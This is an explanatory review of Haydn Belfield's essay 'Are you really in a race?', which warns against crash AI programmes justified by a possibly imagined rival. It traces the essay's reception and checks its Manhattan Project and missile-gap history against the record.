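# Haydn Belfield's essay "Are you really in a race?" and its warning about an AI race

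## What the essay argues, the prize it won and who took it up

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* is an essay on two episodes in the history of nuclear weapons and what they imply for artificial intelligence (AI). Belfield posted it in May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He was then a research associate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, and had worked there since January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's page *Haydn Belfield*. Oxford also lists him as a doctoral candidate, with a thesis on what the arms control of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons can teach those who will have to govern AI.

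Belfield wrote for people who already feared an AI race. Researchers who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI have long argued that competitors in a hurry will skimp on safety. Belfield says that even they might ask a government to start a race if they thought somebody else had already started one, and he tells the story of two men who came to believe this.

Belfield draws mainly on two books, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, a first step towards the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. In the late 1950s he went to work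 on the "missile gap" at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. The missile gap was the false belief in the United States, from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents.

### The argument

Belfield's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Able and well-meaning experts became convinced that they were racing an expansionist, totalitarian power: Nazi Germany in one case, the Soviet Union in the other.
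2. Because they believed this, they called for a crash programme and went to work on it.
3. The rival had no such programme. Hitler decided against one in June 1942, and the Soviet leadership decided against a large missile build-up in 1958.
4. The main effect of the American effort was therefore to bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner. Belfield's estimates are perhaps a decade for the bomb and around five years for ICBMs.
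5. AI experts could repeat the mistake in the next few decades. The likeliest form is a project by the United States, or by the United States and close allies, that its backers justify by fear of a Chinese one.

Belfield calls a crash programme of this kind a "sprint". He bases its size on the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product in its peak year, and translates this into a yearly AI budget of about $84 billion. That sum implies an economy of $21 trillion, so the percentage is a better measure as the economy grows. A sprint is mistaken if a country's leaders begin or continue it because of a rival programme that does not exist or is far smaller than they believe.

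A sprint in AI would start with the perception of an "AGI gap", meaning that an opponent has a real chance, above 10%, of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is an AI system able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A country could have such a chance without sprinting, just because it has good laboratories, so an AGI gap might be real even if the rival is not sprinting. Belfield tends to treat the two as one, but his advice depends on whether the rival is sprinting.

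In 2022 some people in the AI risk community argued that China had few researchers working on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), and that an authoritarian government would misuse powerful AI. Belfield does not deny either claim, but neither is evidence that China is sprinting to build powerful AI. He also heard a race narrative in Washington, meaning a public claim that two countries are competing to reach a decisive technology first, whether or not they are. His example is Senator Tom Cotton's rhetoric.

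A mistaken sprint can also help create the race its backers feared. Belfield places such cases within the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations in which one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel threatened and respond, and all end up less secure. He therefore cares about how a technology arrives as well as when. In his account, the United States intensified the arms race by introducing ICBMs quickly and fearfully at a tense moment of the Cold War.

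Belfield writes that the nuclear scientists were arguably right, given what they knew at the time, to work on a bomb that would deter Hitler. He is more critical of what followed. In the comments under the essay, he points out that accurate information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961, but the build-up continued.

### Three lessons

Belfield's main lesson is that people should be highly confident they are in a race, with a rival sprint already under way, before they call for a sprint or join one. He suggests checking whether leading researchers "go dark" and stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are and what they are used for, how much governments spend, and what spies and public sources reveal. He praises the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, for this kind of work. Its researchers had found that the United States and its allies dominated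 the supply chain for computer chips, and that over 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and generally did. Checking early matters because, as Belfield agreed with one commenter, stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

Belfield also advises experts to be careful when somebody stresses secrecy. Some secrecy is justified, such as to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but in both of his historical cases it helped preserve the mistaken belief in a race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after he learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling colleagues why. In 1961 the US government gave the estimate that disproved the missile gap a classification above Top Secret. People who fear for their security clearance keep their doubts to themselves. Belfield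 adds, following Ellsberg, that secrecy also has a glamour that flatters those who are let in.

This is in tension with the advice to check for a race. Some of the best evidence about a rival's programme would come from intelligence agencies, but Ellsberg went wrong because he trusted classified estimates. An AI expert who sees secret evidence of a Chinese sprint would have reason to take it seriously and, by Belfield's account, reason to distrust it, and the essay gives no rule for deciding between the two.

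The remaining lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. A sprint needs experts to argue for it and then to do the work. Belfield believes, for example, that AI researchers' overwhelming opposition to working on lethal autonomous weapons slowed the American drive towards them. A reader objected that Szilárd and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong end. Belfield replied that experts should not advocate for a sprint on the theory that it is coming anyway and that loud supporters will at least get to shape it. He added that they can leave, or threaten to leave, once they find out that there is no race. He thought it striking that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign.

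### The comparison with RAND

A good part of the essay describes the mood at RAND in the late 1950s, as Ellsberg remembered it. The analysts believed they understood the coming danger better than the generals, Congress or even the President. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. The building's lights stayed on all night, and people talked only about work over lunch. When he gave an opinion at an early meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him flatly that he was wrong. Ellsberg was delighted, because this was how clever friends talked to each other. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

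Belfield tells his readers they should recognise this. He found the same urgency, sense of mission, feeling of secret insight and lack of diversity among people who work on AI risk, and, for some, the same high starting salaries. He had also heard some of them make the same remark about pensions.

The people at RAND were clever and conscientious and thought about little besides the race, yet they did not notice that it was a false one. The comparison therefore gives readers who accept the history a reason to doubt that they would notice either. Belfield bluntly says that the reader is not smarter than Einstein, Fermi and Oppenheimer. That is a reason for humility, but the comparison is not evidence about China, and it leaves open how often such groups go wrong. It also doesn't show that an intense, close-knit group is more likely than other people to misjudge a rival, since a group that had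 judged its rival correctly might have worked the same hours in the same mood.

### The contest

On 1 June 2022 Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) opened a competition for criticism of effective altruism, in a post titled *Announcing a contest*. They invited critical work of any kind on the movement's ideas, organisations and practices, including "red teaming", which means looking for the strongest reasonable case against something regardless of one's own view. They wanted to reward entries by how much they changed a judge's mind about something important. Belfield's essay was already online, but it was eligible because the organisers had announced their plans on 25 March and accepted anything published from that day on.

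The contest drew 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. Belfield's essay won one of seven second prizes of $5,000, in a group the judges described as critiques of specific concepts and assumptions. The judges found the story compelling and thought many people would do well to take its point more to heart. They particularly liked that Belfield described concretely how a catastrophe might happen and grounded the description in history. One judge, who read 170 of the entries, placed it among five picks for improving effective altruism. The judge had worried that people in AI risk circles were adopting one another's beliefs in a cascade, and saw the essay as a subtle way to make them stop and think.

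The judges criticized the essay's suggestions for the effective altruism community as vague, and they were unsure how far people already understood the recommendations it implied.

Both complaints are partly right. Belfield writes that the AI risk community generally accepts the importance of knowing whether a rival is sprinting, and that he only wants to underline it. As for vagueness, his list of things to monitor is reasonably concrete, but he does not say who should do the monitoring, how much evidence would justify high confidence, or what a researcher should do if the evidence stays mixed. The prize is evidence that the essay persuaded informed readers within the movement. It is weak evidence that the history is right, because the organisers promised only that at least two people would read each entry, and they asked the judges mainly how far it had changed their minds.

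### From the forum to the Bulletin

Christian Ruhl, who was about to publish a report on autonomous weapons, was one of the first people to comment on the essay. He thought Belfield had neglected the possibility that the scientists' fears were correct. The two got in touch and decided to write an article together, as Ruhl recounts in a forum post about it. The article appeared on 14 July 2022 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded.

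In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Ruhl kept the two historical cases but changed much else. They wrote for American policy makers and covered supposed races in space, cyber and hypersonic weapons as well as AI, but did not mention AGI or the mood at RAND. Instead of advising scientists about their own power, they advised governments to gather intelligence vigorously and assess it soberly. They borrowed the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up that poorly matches a state's security environment. They also stated the caveats much more firmly, writing that some sprints are not mistaken and that some mistaken ones do little harm.

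In the article, Belfield and Ruhl also make a point about AI that is not in the essay. They suggest that software capabilities may be harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake an advance in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. If that is right, a false belief in an AI gap could be harder to correct than the missile gap was, because analysts could eventually count missiles.

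In December 2022 the Bulletin gave Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl its Leonard M. Rieser Award. The Bulletin's editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, praised their case against costly reactions to supposed threats and singled out their caveats, as the Cambridge centre reported in *The Bulletin names Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl 2022 Leonard M. Rieser Award recipients*.

### Who cited it, and what they took

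A mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum lists 35 posts and comments that link to the essay, including some duplicates, all on the forum or its sister site LessWrong. The best known is by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Grace appears to have drawn very little on Belfield's essay. The link is most likely in a footnote on arms races between superpowers, where she mentions a piece that she had not read but had heard was an elaboration of the theme.

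Her argument is nevertheless a useful companion to his, because she asks a different question. Belfield asks whether the rival is racing. Grace asks whether racing would pay even if the rival were. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected results are these:

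| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | you 0, other 0 | you −10, other −1 |
| **You build** | you −1, other −10 | you −6, other −6 |

The best choice is to copy the other player, because 0 is better than −1 and −6 is better than −10. Building would always be the better choice if disaster were very unlikely, and never if it were nearly certain. Belfield's warning therefore matters most between these extremes, where the right choice depends on what the other side is doing. A player who wrongly believes that the other is building will build too, and both will do worse than if they had known the truth. Grace has since restated her own point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that even if companies and countries are very visibly racing, going fast may not serve even their selfish interests.

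Garrison Lovely's article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* came out in November 2024, on the day a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was close to the event Belfield had imagined, except that the call came from a commission on relations with China instead of from AI scientists. One of the commissioners told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found no evidence for that claim in the commission's report of nearly 800 pages. He closes with the same comparison as Belfield, the missile gap and the four ICBMs that the Soviet Union turned out to have. Lovely does not name Belfield in the article, though the versions on both forums link to Belfield's essay, and he could equally have found the comparison in Ellsberg's memoir.

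The most practical use of the idea is in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led American AGI project could limit its risks. It cites the Bulletin article to support a proposal for a separate body to track Chinese progress. The people building AGI would be excluded from this body because they would have a motive to exaggerate China's achievements. The body would monitor the energy use of data centres, the effect of export controls and the smuggling of chips. This partly answers the complaint that Belfield's suggestions were vague. The paper is less careful with the history. It attributes the Manhattan Project's haste to mistaken assessments of both German and Soviet progress towards nuclear weapons. In Belfield and Ruhl's account, however, the wartime fear was of Germany, and the later mistake about the Soviet Union concerned missiles.

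Belfield has advised the British and American governments, among others, according to the University of Oxford, but there is no public sign that this essay or the Bulletin article changed a government's decision. The race narrative was in place before he wrote. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the lasting influence of a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, whose members warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. Official language has since moved further from Belfield's advice. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which contributors to Lawfare quote and criticise, compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

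## The two historical cases checked against the record

Historians and declassified documents support the central claim in both of Belfield's cases. Germany never made an industrial-scale effort to build an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961. But some of the essay's dates and numbers are wrong, and its claims about cause and effect are harder to defend.

### Szilárd, Einstein and the letter

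Szilárd feared a German bomb before anybody had split a uranium atom. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), his biographer explains that Szilárd had thought of the chain reaction with little training and assumed that German scientists could do the same. Belfield writes that Szilárd kept the idea secret for six years, which is only roughly right. In *Reminiscences*, Szilárd (1968) recalled mentioning it to several people, including the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, who showed no enthusiasm. The British Admiralty made his patent secret in 1936. In December 1938 Szilárd gave up and wrote to the Admiralty that the patent need not stay secret. That month two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and he sent a telegram withdrawing the letter.

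Belfield's timeline in *Are you really in a race?* describes Einstein's letter to Roosevelt of 2 August 1939 as advocating a Manhattan Project. Einstein asked for much less. He warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines. He suggested that the president appoint somebody to stay in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium and help find money for experiments in university laboratories.

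Even Einstein's first letter to Roosevelt got a slow response. Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939. At its first meeting, a general asked the physicists how much money they wanted, and one of them, probably Edward Teller, said $6,000. The money had still not arrived by the spring of 1940. Szilárd then drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that unless the funds arrived, Szilárd would publish a paper on how a uranium chain reaction could work. The threat, which Lanouette calls blackmail in *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, worked.

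The United States finally acted largely because of British work. In the summer of 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists who had studied the question for over a year, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October. Fear of a German bomb remains the main motive, since the British were afraid of Germany too, but Szilárd's letter alone did not start a sprint.

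Belfield calls Einstein a key participant, but Einstein's part was limited to signing the letter, sending more letters later, and assuring the FBI in an interview that Szilárd and Fermi were trustworthy. He had not thought of a chain reaction until Szilárd explained it to him. Belfield also writes, without giving a source, that Einstein and Ellsberg each described their involvement as the greatest mistake of their life. The usual source for Einstein's remark is the chemist Linus Pauling, who noted it down after a conversation in 1954. In Pauling's version, Einstein was speaking of signing the letter, and added that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification. In the passage Belfield quotes, Ellsberg judges himself and his colleagues harshly but does not call the work his greatest mistake. Szilárd's best-known remark expresses dread more than regret. After the first chain reaction,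 in December 1942, he told Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind, but he kept working on the project.

### What Germany was doing, and when the Allies knew

Belfield gives three reasons for the German decision of June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to matter in the war. Materials and labour were scarce. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The first two reasons are enough to explain the decision. The third comes from Speer's memoirs, which he published more than twenty years after the war.

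It is also too simple to speak of one decision by Hitler. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, which summarises work by the historian Alex Wellerstein, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never expanded it into a large industrial programme.

The order of events matters for Belfield's argument, because Roosevelt approved the American programme in 1941, eight months before Germany decided against a sprint. The German effort was already weaker than the Americans feared, but no spy could have reported a decision Germany had not yet made. Better intelligence could not have shown that the United States was wrong to begin, but from the middle of 1942 it could have shown that the main reason for continuing had gone.

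The British may have had some of the evidence by then. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, a source at a Norwegian plant told them that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The Germans wanted heavy water for a reactor, where it slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. The article treats these small deliveries as confirmation that the German work was experimental, and calls it regrettable that the British did not tell the Americans. The deliveries fit a small research programme but do not confirm one, because a country can also make a bomb by enriching uranium, which requires no heavy water. The article's claim that the United States had not yet launched its own programme is also misleading, since the US Army took over the work in June 1942.

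The Americans assumed the worst. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American scientists began gathering intelligence on the German programme through their own contacts in 1942, and learned very little that anyone could act on. Groves took control of the effort in the summer of 1943. His investigators, known as the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies through Europe. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told them that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, though neither had worked for the Germans. By November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

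The United States therefore took more than two years to discover that its rival had dropped out, and for the first of those years it had no proper organisation for finding out. This delay supports Belfield's advice to check whether there is a race better than anything else in the Manhattan Project's history.

### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Belfield took his version of Rotblat's departure from Ellsberg. Rotblat's own account, which he published in 1985, differs from it in several ways.

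Rotblat's doubts began well before he heard that Germany had no bomb programme. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold the Germans down. He also saw that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

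When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory where he worked, its intelligence chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove some of the conversations and dates in it. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat does not mention the threat of deportation that Ellsberg reported, which would have made little sense because he was asking to go home. But he said in another interview, summarised by Digital Commonwealth, that the authorities nearly stopped him from leaving.

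The order to keep quiet was real, but it probably made less difference than Belfield suggests. An early commenter on his essay pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information available to every scientist at Los Alamos. Rotblat gave other reasons why people stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He wrote that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

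None of these people needed to believe in a German bomb to carry on. Wellerstein argues that the project's aim gradually shifted from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use against Japan. By the time evidence arrived that Germany had no bomb, much of the project no longer depended on the fear of one.

### The missile gap in the declassified estimates

The belief in a missile gap began with real Soviet successes. The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which Belfield treats as the counterpart of Einstein's letter because it warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. Ellsberg remembered that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought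 the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959 with a crash effort. Analysts at RAND feared that such a force could destroy most American bombers before they took off.

American intelligence agencies combined their views in National Intelligence Estimates, in which an agency could record its dissent. The forecasts made in 1960 that appear below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June 1961 figures from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

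| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | a few | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | about 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

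Belfield's timeline dates the collapse of the missile gap to 7 June 1961, with an estimate that only four Soviet ICBMs had been seen. But the estimate of that date put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. The sharp correction came in September, and even then the main figure was 10 to 25.

The number four comes from Ellsberg, who wrote that the Soviets had exactly four missiles, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. Wellerstein interviewed Ellsberg at length and was very impressed by his recall, and Ellsberg had made extensive notes in the 1970s. But Wellerstein warns on his blog, Restricted Data, that a historian would want corroboration. Four may be close to the truth, since the analysts' low figure in September allowed for only a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. However, the agencies gave the President higher figures. By those, the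 missile gap still favored the United States, but by between about two to one and four to one instead of ten to one.

The June estimate also shows how little evidence supported the classified numbers. The agencies could not confirm the location of any launch site other than the test range. They based their figure mainly on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgement about how much they had probably missed. In a more highly classified annex, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that indirect evidence played a much larger part in the missile estimates than in the bomber estimates. By September the agencies had new evidence, above all from Corona, the first American spy satellites, which John D. Gresham credits with making the estimates credible.

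The Army and Navy had been closest to the truth in June. Belfield writes that their dissent in the 1950s was sidelined, but by 1961, at least, any official with access to the estimate could find their dissent in its footnotes. Each service had reasons to prefer a certain number. The Air Force ran the American ICBM programme, and its bomber and missile command wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. They could have been right because they judged the evidence better, or because a low number suited them.

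The September estimate also complicates Belfield's claim that the Soviet Union decided against a build-up in 1958. American analysts believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, while urgently developing a better missile. They thought Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as possible. They also counted about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, so the Soviet Union was building many missiles, but few that could reach America.

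This weakens an inference Ellsberg drew from the number four. He thought Khrushchev had deliberately given up the chance of a disarming first strike, and that this all but ruled out a Soviet plan for world conquest. But a leader waiting for a better missile might have behaved the same way.

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a public speech, influenced by Ellsberg, that let the Soviets know the US government was aware there was no missile gap. Belfield suggests that the Soviet Union responded nine days later with the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear test in history. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have been the only reason for it.

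The United States had a forecast of at most 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, but it continued its build-up and went on to build around a thousand Minuteman missiles.

### Did the sprints bring the weapons forward?

Belfield's estimate that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade is reasonable, but it can't be made very precise. He argues that the United States would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4% of GDP on a bomb after the war, and that the Soviets caught up in four years only through espionage. The British and Soviet programmes give some idea of what might have happened without the Manhattan Project. Britain had shown on paper in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but could not afford to build one during the war, and tested its first in October 1952. The Soviet Union started a small project during the war and tested a bomb in August 1949. Houghton notes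 that American intelligence had thought 1953 the earliest probable date.

These dates all come from a world where everyone knew after Hiroshima that the bomb worked. The British had helped to build it, and Soviet spies had stolen much of the design. Without the Manhattan Project, Britain and the Soviet Union would have started with less knowledge and probably taken several years longer. But physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Cold War would have given governments a new reason to use that knowledge.

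Belfield wonders whether international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in March 1953. That would have required a delay of nearly eight years without Stalin getting the bomb first. A Soviet monopoly under Stalin would have been much like what Szilárd feared from Hitler.

Another difficulty is that the decade is an estimate of the delay if the United States had never sprinted. American leaders could not have learned of Germany's decision before it was made in mid-1942. By then they already had an approved programme, a British finding that the bomb was feasible and a war with Japan. Learning the truth at that point would probably have gained much less time than never sprinting.

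The claim that the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years is weaker. The Soviet Union had tested a working ICBM before the Gaither Report existed, so fear of a gap cannot have led to the first ICBM. The American missile was also already well into development. Belfield's timeline lists a failed American test on 11 June 1957, nearly four months before Sputnik, and a rocket of that size takes years to develop. Histories of Atlas, the first American ICBM, generally report that Eisenhower gave the programme the highest national priority in September 1955. Officials feared Soviet missiles then too, but they were right that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM.

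The missile gap could still have affected how many missiles the United States built, and how quickly. Belfield gets his five years by assuming that the Americans would otherwise have waited until Soviet forces began to grow. But Soviet plans depended partly on American ones. The agencies noted in June 1961 that the spread of protected American missiles would probably affect how many the Soviets wanted. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1964) forecast some hundreds of Soviet launchers by the end of the decade. A slower American build-up might have meant a slower Soviet one, in which case the delay could have been longer than five years. If the Air Force would have got its missiles anyway, the delay could have been close to zero. Belfield also gives no cost for the missile programme, so it is unclear whether the programme was large enough to count as a sprint by his measure.

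In both cases the work continued after the government knew that the rival was far behind. Belfield takes this as a sign that sprints are hard to stop. It may equally show that fear of the rival was only one of several motives, along with the war against Japan, distrust of the Soviet Union and the ambitions of the Air Force. The more those other motives mattered, the less a correct view of the rival would have delayed the weapons.

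### What secrecy did

Secrecy about the bomb began with Szilárd. In the 1930s he urged other physicists not to publish work that might help Germany, and Fermi hated the idea. The secrecy may have worked. In 1940 he and Fermi found that commercial graphite contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops a chain reaction, and they kept their results secret. The Germans tried commercial graphite, failed, and turned to heavy water from Norway, but Norwegian saboteurs and Allied attacks cut off the supply.

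American secrecy also kept the Germans from learning that they had a rival. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) reports that after the war Walter Gerlach, one of the leaders of the German programme, told a British officer that they had known "absolutely nothing" about uranium work in enemy countries. This is a serious argument for secrecy that Belfield does not consider. If Hitler had known about the Manhattan Project, he might have ordered a German one, which would have made the race real.

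The silence had the opposite effect on the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, correctly guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Belfield recommends watching for the same sign, researchers who "go dark".

Szilárd came to regret what he had started. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities of using the bomb. Lanouette counts 155 signatures from Manhattan Project scientists, while Belfield gives 70. The Army delayed the petition, classified it after the war and released it only in 1961. Szilárd later said the project's most powerful weapon was the "SECRET" stamp. This secrecy kept dissent over the use of the bomb from the public, but it had little to do with whether anyone still believed in a German bomb.

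Most of the damage in the missile gap case came from Soviet secrecy. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the Soviet Union was a closed country about which the United States had few sources. Khrushchev, meanwhile, boasted that he was turning out missiles like sausages. In a memorandum for President Kennedy on 6 September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, the CIA noted that Soviet propaganda had worked hard to create an image of great strength in ICBMs. Belfield puts more emphasis on the fact that the American estimate that corrected the mistake was classified, but Gilpatric gave his speech only about a month after that estimate.

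American classification did its harm earlier, while the estimates were still wrong. Secrecy kept people without a clearance from seeing how weak the evidence was, and it led cleared people such as Ellsberg to mistake guesses for knowledge.

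## Whether two cases can support the warning

The German bomb and the missile gap show that able people can start a crash programme against a rival who is barely trying, or continue one after the rival has dropped out, but not how often this happens. Several readers raised this and other objections in the comments on *Are you really in a race?*, and Belfield answered most of them.

### The choice of cases

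A commenter named Stefan complained that both main cases fit the warning. Belfield spends only one short paragraph on opposite mistakes and correct assessments, and draws no lessons from them. Stefan would have preferred a survey of all the relevant cases, to see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

Belfield largely agreed, writing that the essay would "quite clearly be inadequate" as evidence of an overall pattern. He had not defined the full set of cases, critics could say he had picked his two by their outcome, and he had relied mainly on quotations from two books. He wanted to give people, especially machine learning researchers who know little history, a memorable example so that one day they would stop and ask whether they were in Ellsberg's situation.

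This defends the stories well, but the advice less well. A single example is enough to justify asking whether a race is real. But Belfield also tells people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint themselves. The right level of confidence depends on how common and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and two cases are too few to establish that.

A wider set of cases points both ways:

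| Case | What one side believed | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers | It had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built 93 in all | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s | The United States was ahead and would cheat on the 1972 ban | President Nixon had closed the American programme | Too high |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1953 was the most probable date | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 | Too low |
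| Soviet missiles in the 1960s | American forecasts of future deployments | The Soviet Union often deployed more | Too low |

Belfield describes both overestimates as mistaken races. During the bomber gap the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, though many of these were medium bombers that the Air Force had ordered before the scare. The Soviet Union's mistake led, at least in part, to the largest biological weapons programme in history.

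The finding about missiles in the 1960s comes from Albert Wohlstetter, one of the RAND strategists on Belfield's list of brilliant people who were wrong about the missile gap. In 1974 Wohlstetter compared official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were often too low. In 1964, for example, the CIA forecast some hundreds of Soviet ICBM launchers, but by 1970 there were more than a thousand. Wohlstetter was arguing against the popular view that American exaggeration drove the arms race, so he had a reason to emphasize low forecasts. The forecasts he studied also date from after the missile gap had collapsed, when analysts may have been overcorrecting.

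The opposite of a mistaken sprint would be a country failing to sprint and suffering for it. Neither of these underestimates had that result, because the United States already had atomic bombs in 1949 and a large missile force in the 1960s.

In 2022 Belfield said it was an open question whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, and hoped somebody would study it, perhaps just for the United States during and after the Second World War. He saw some reasons to expect overestimates, since governments are fearful and cautious, and armed forces and their suppliers get more money if the threat looks large. Wohlstetter's comparison is a systematic count, but only of one country's forecasts about one rival's missiles. Even a full count of bad forecasts would not show how many led to a sprint.

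### Hindsight

Christian Ruhl, who later wrote the *Bulletin* article with Belfield, suspected hindsight bias. When the scientists made their choice, a murderous totalitarian regime might have got the bomb first and used it to become a permanent regional power or worse. Ruhl did not think scepticism was obviously the right response to such uncertainty. He wanted to weigh the possible outcomes, and on that basis he thought the scientists and the American leadership had decided correctly.

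Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, and that he was interested in what accurate information could have changed. Another commenter asked how anyone could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield answered that holding back was the normal choice, since Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all saw that a bomb would cost a huge amount and probably come too late to matter. But the United States was far richer than any of them, and Britain helped the Americans rather than simply holding back.

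Ruhl is right about the decision to start, and Belfield more or less concedes it.

### Power and the failure to stop

Few scientists followed Rotblat out of the Manhattan Project. A commenter named Pablo drew a separate lesson from this, that people who have invested heavily in a project are unlikely to abandon it just because the reason for it has gone.

Belfield agreed, and compared the American biological weapons programme, which Nixon ended unilaterally, with the Soviet one, which Brezhnev enlarged. The Soviet programme gave many officials, officers and managers a stake in its growth, and their lobbying shaped what the leadership thought the country needed. Another commenter suggested that the essay's moral should instead be that people in a race should keep checking that it is still happening.

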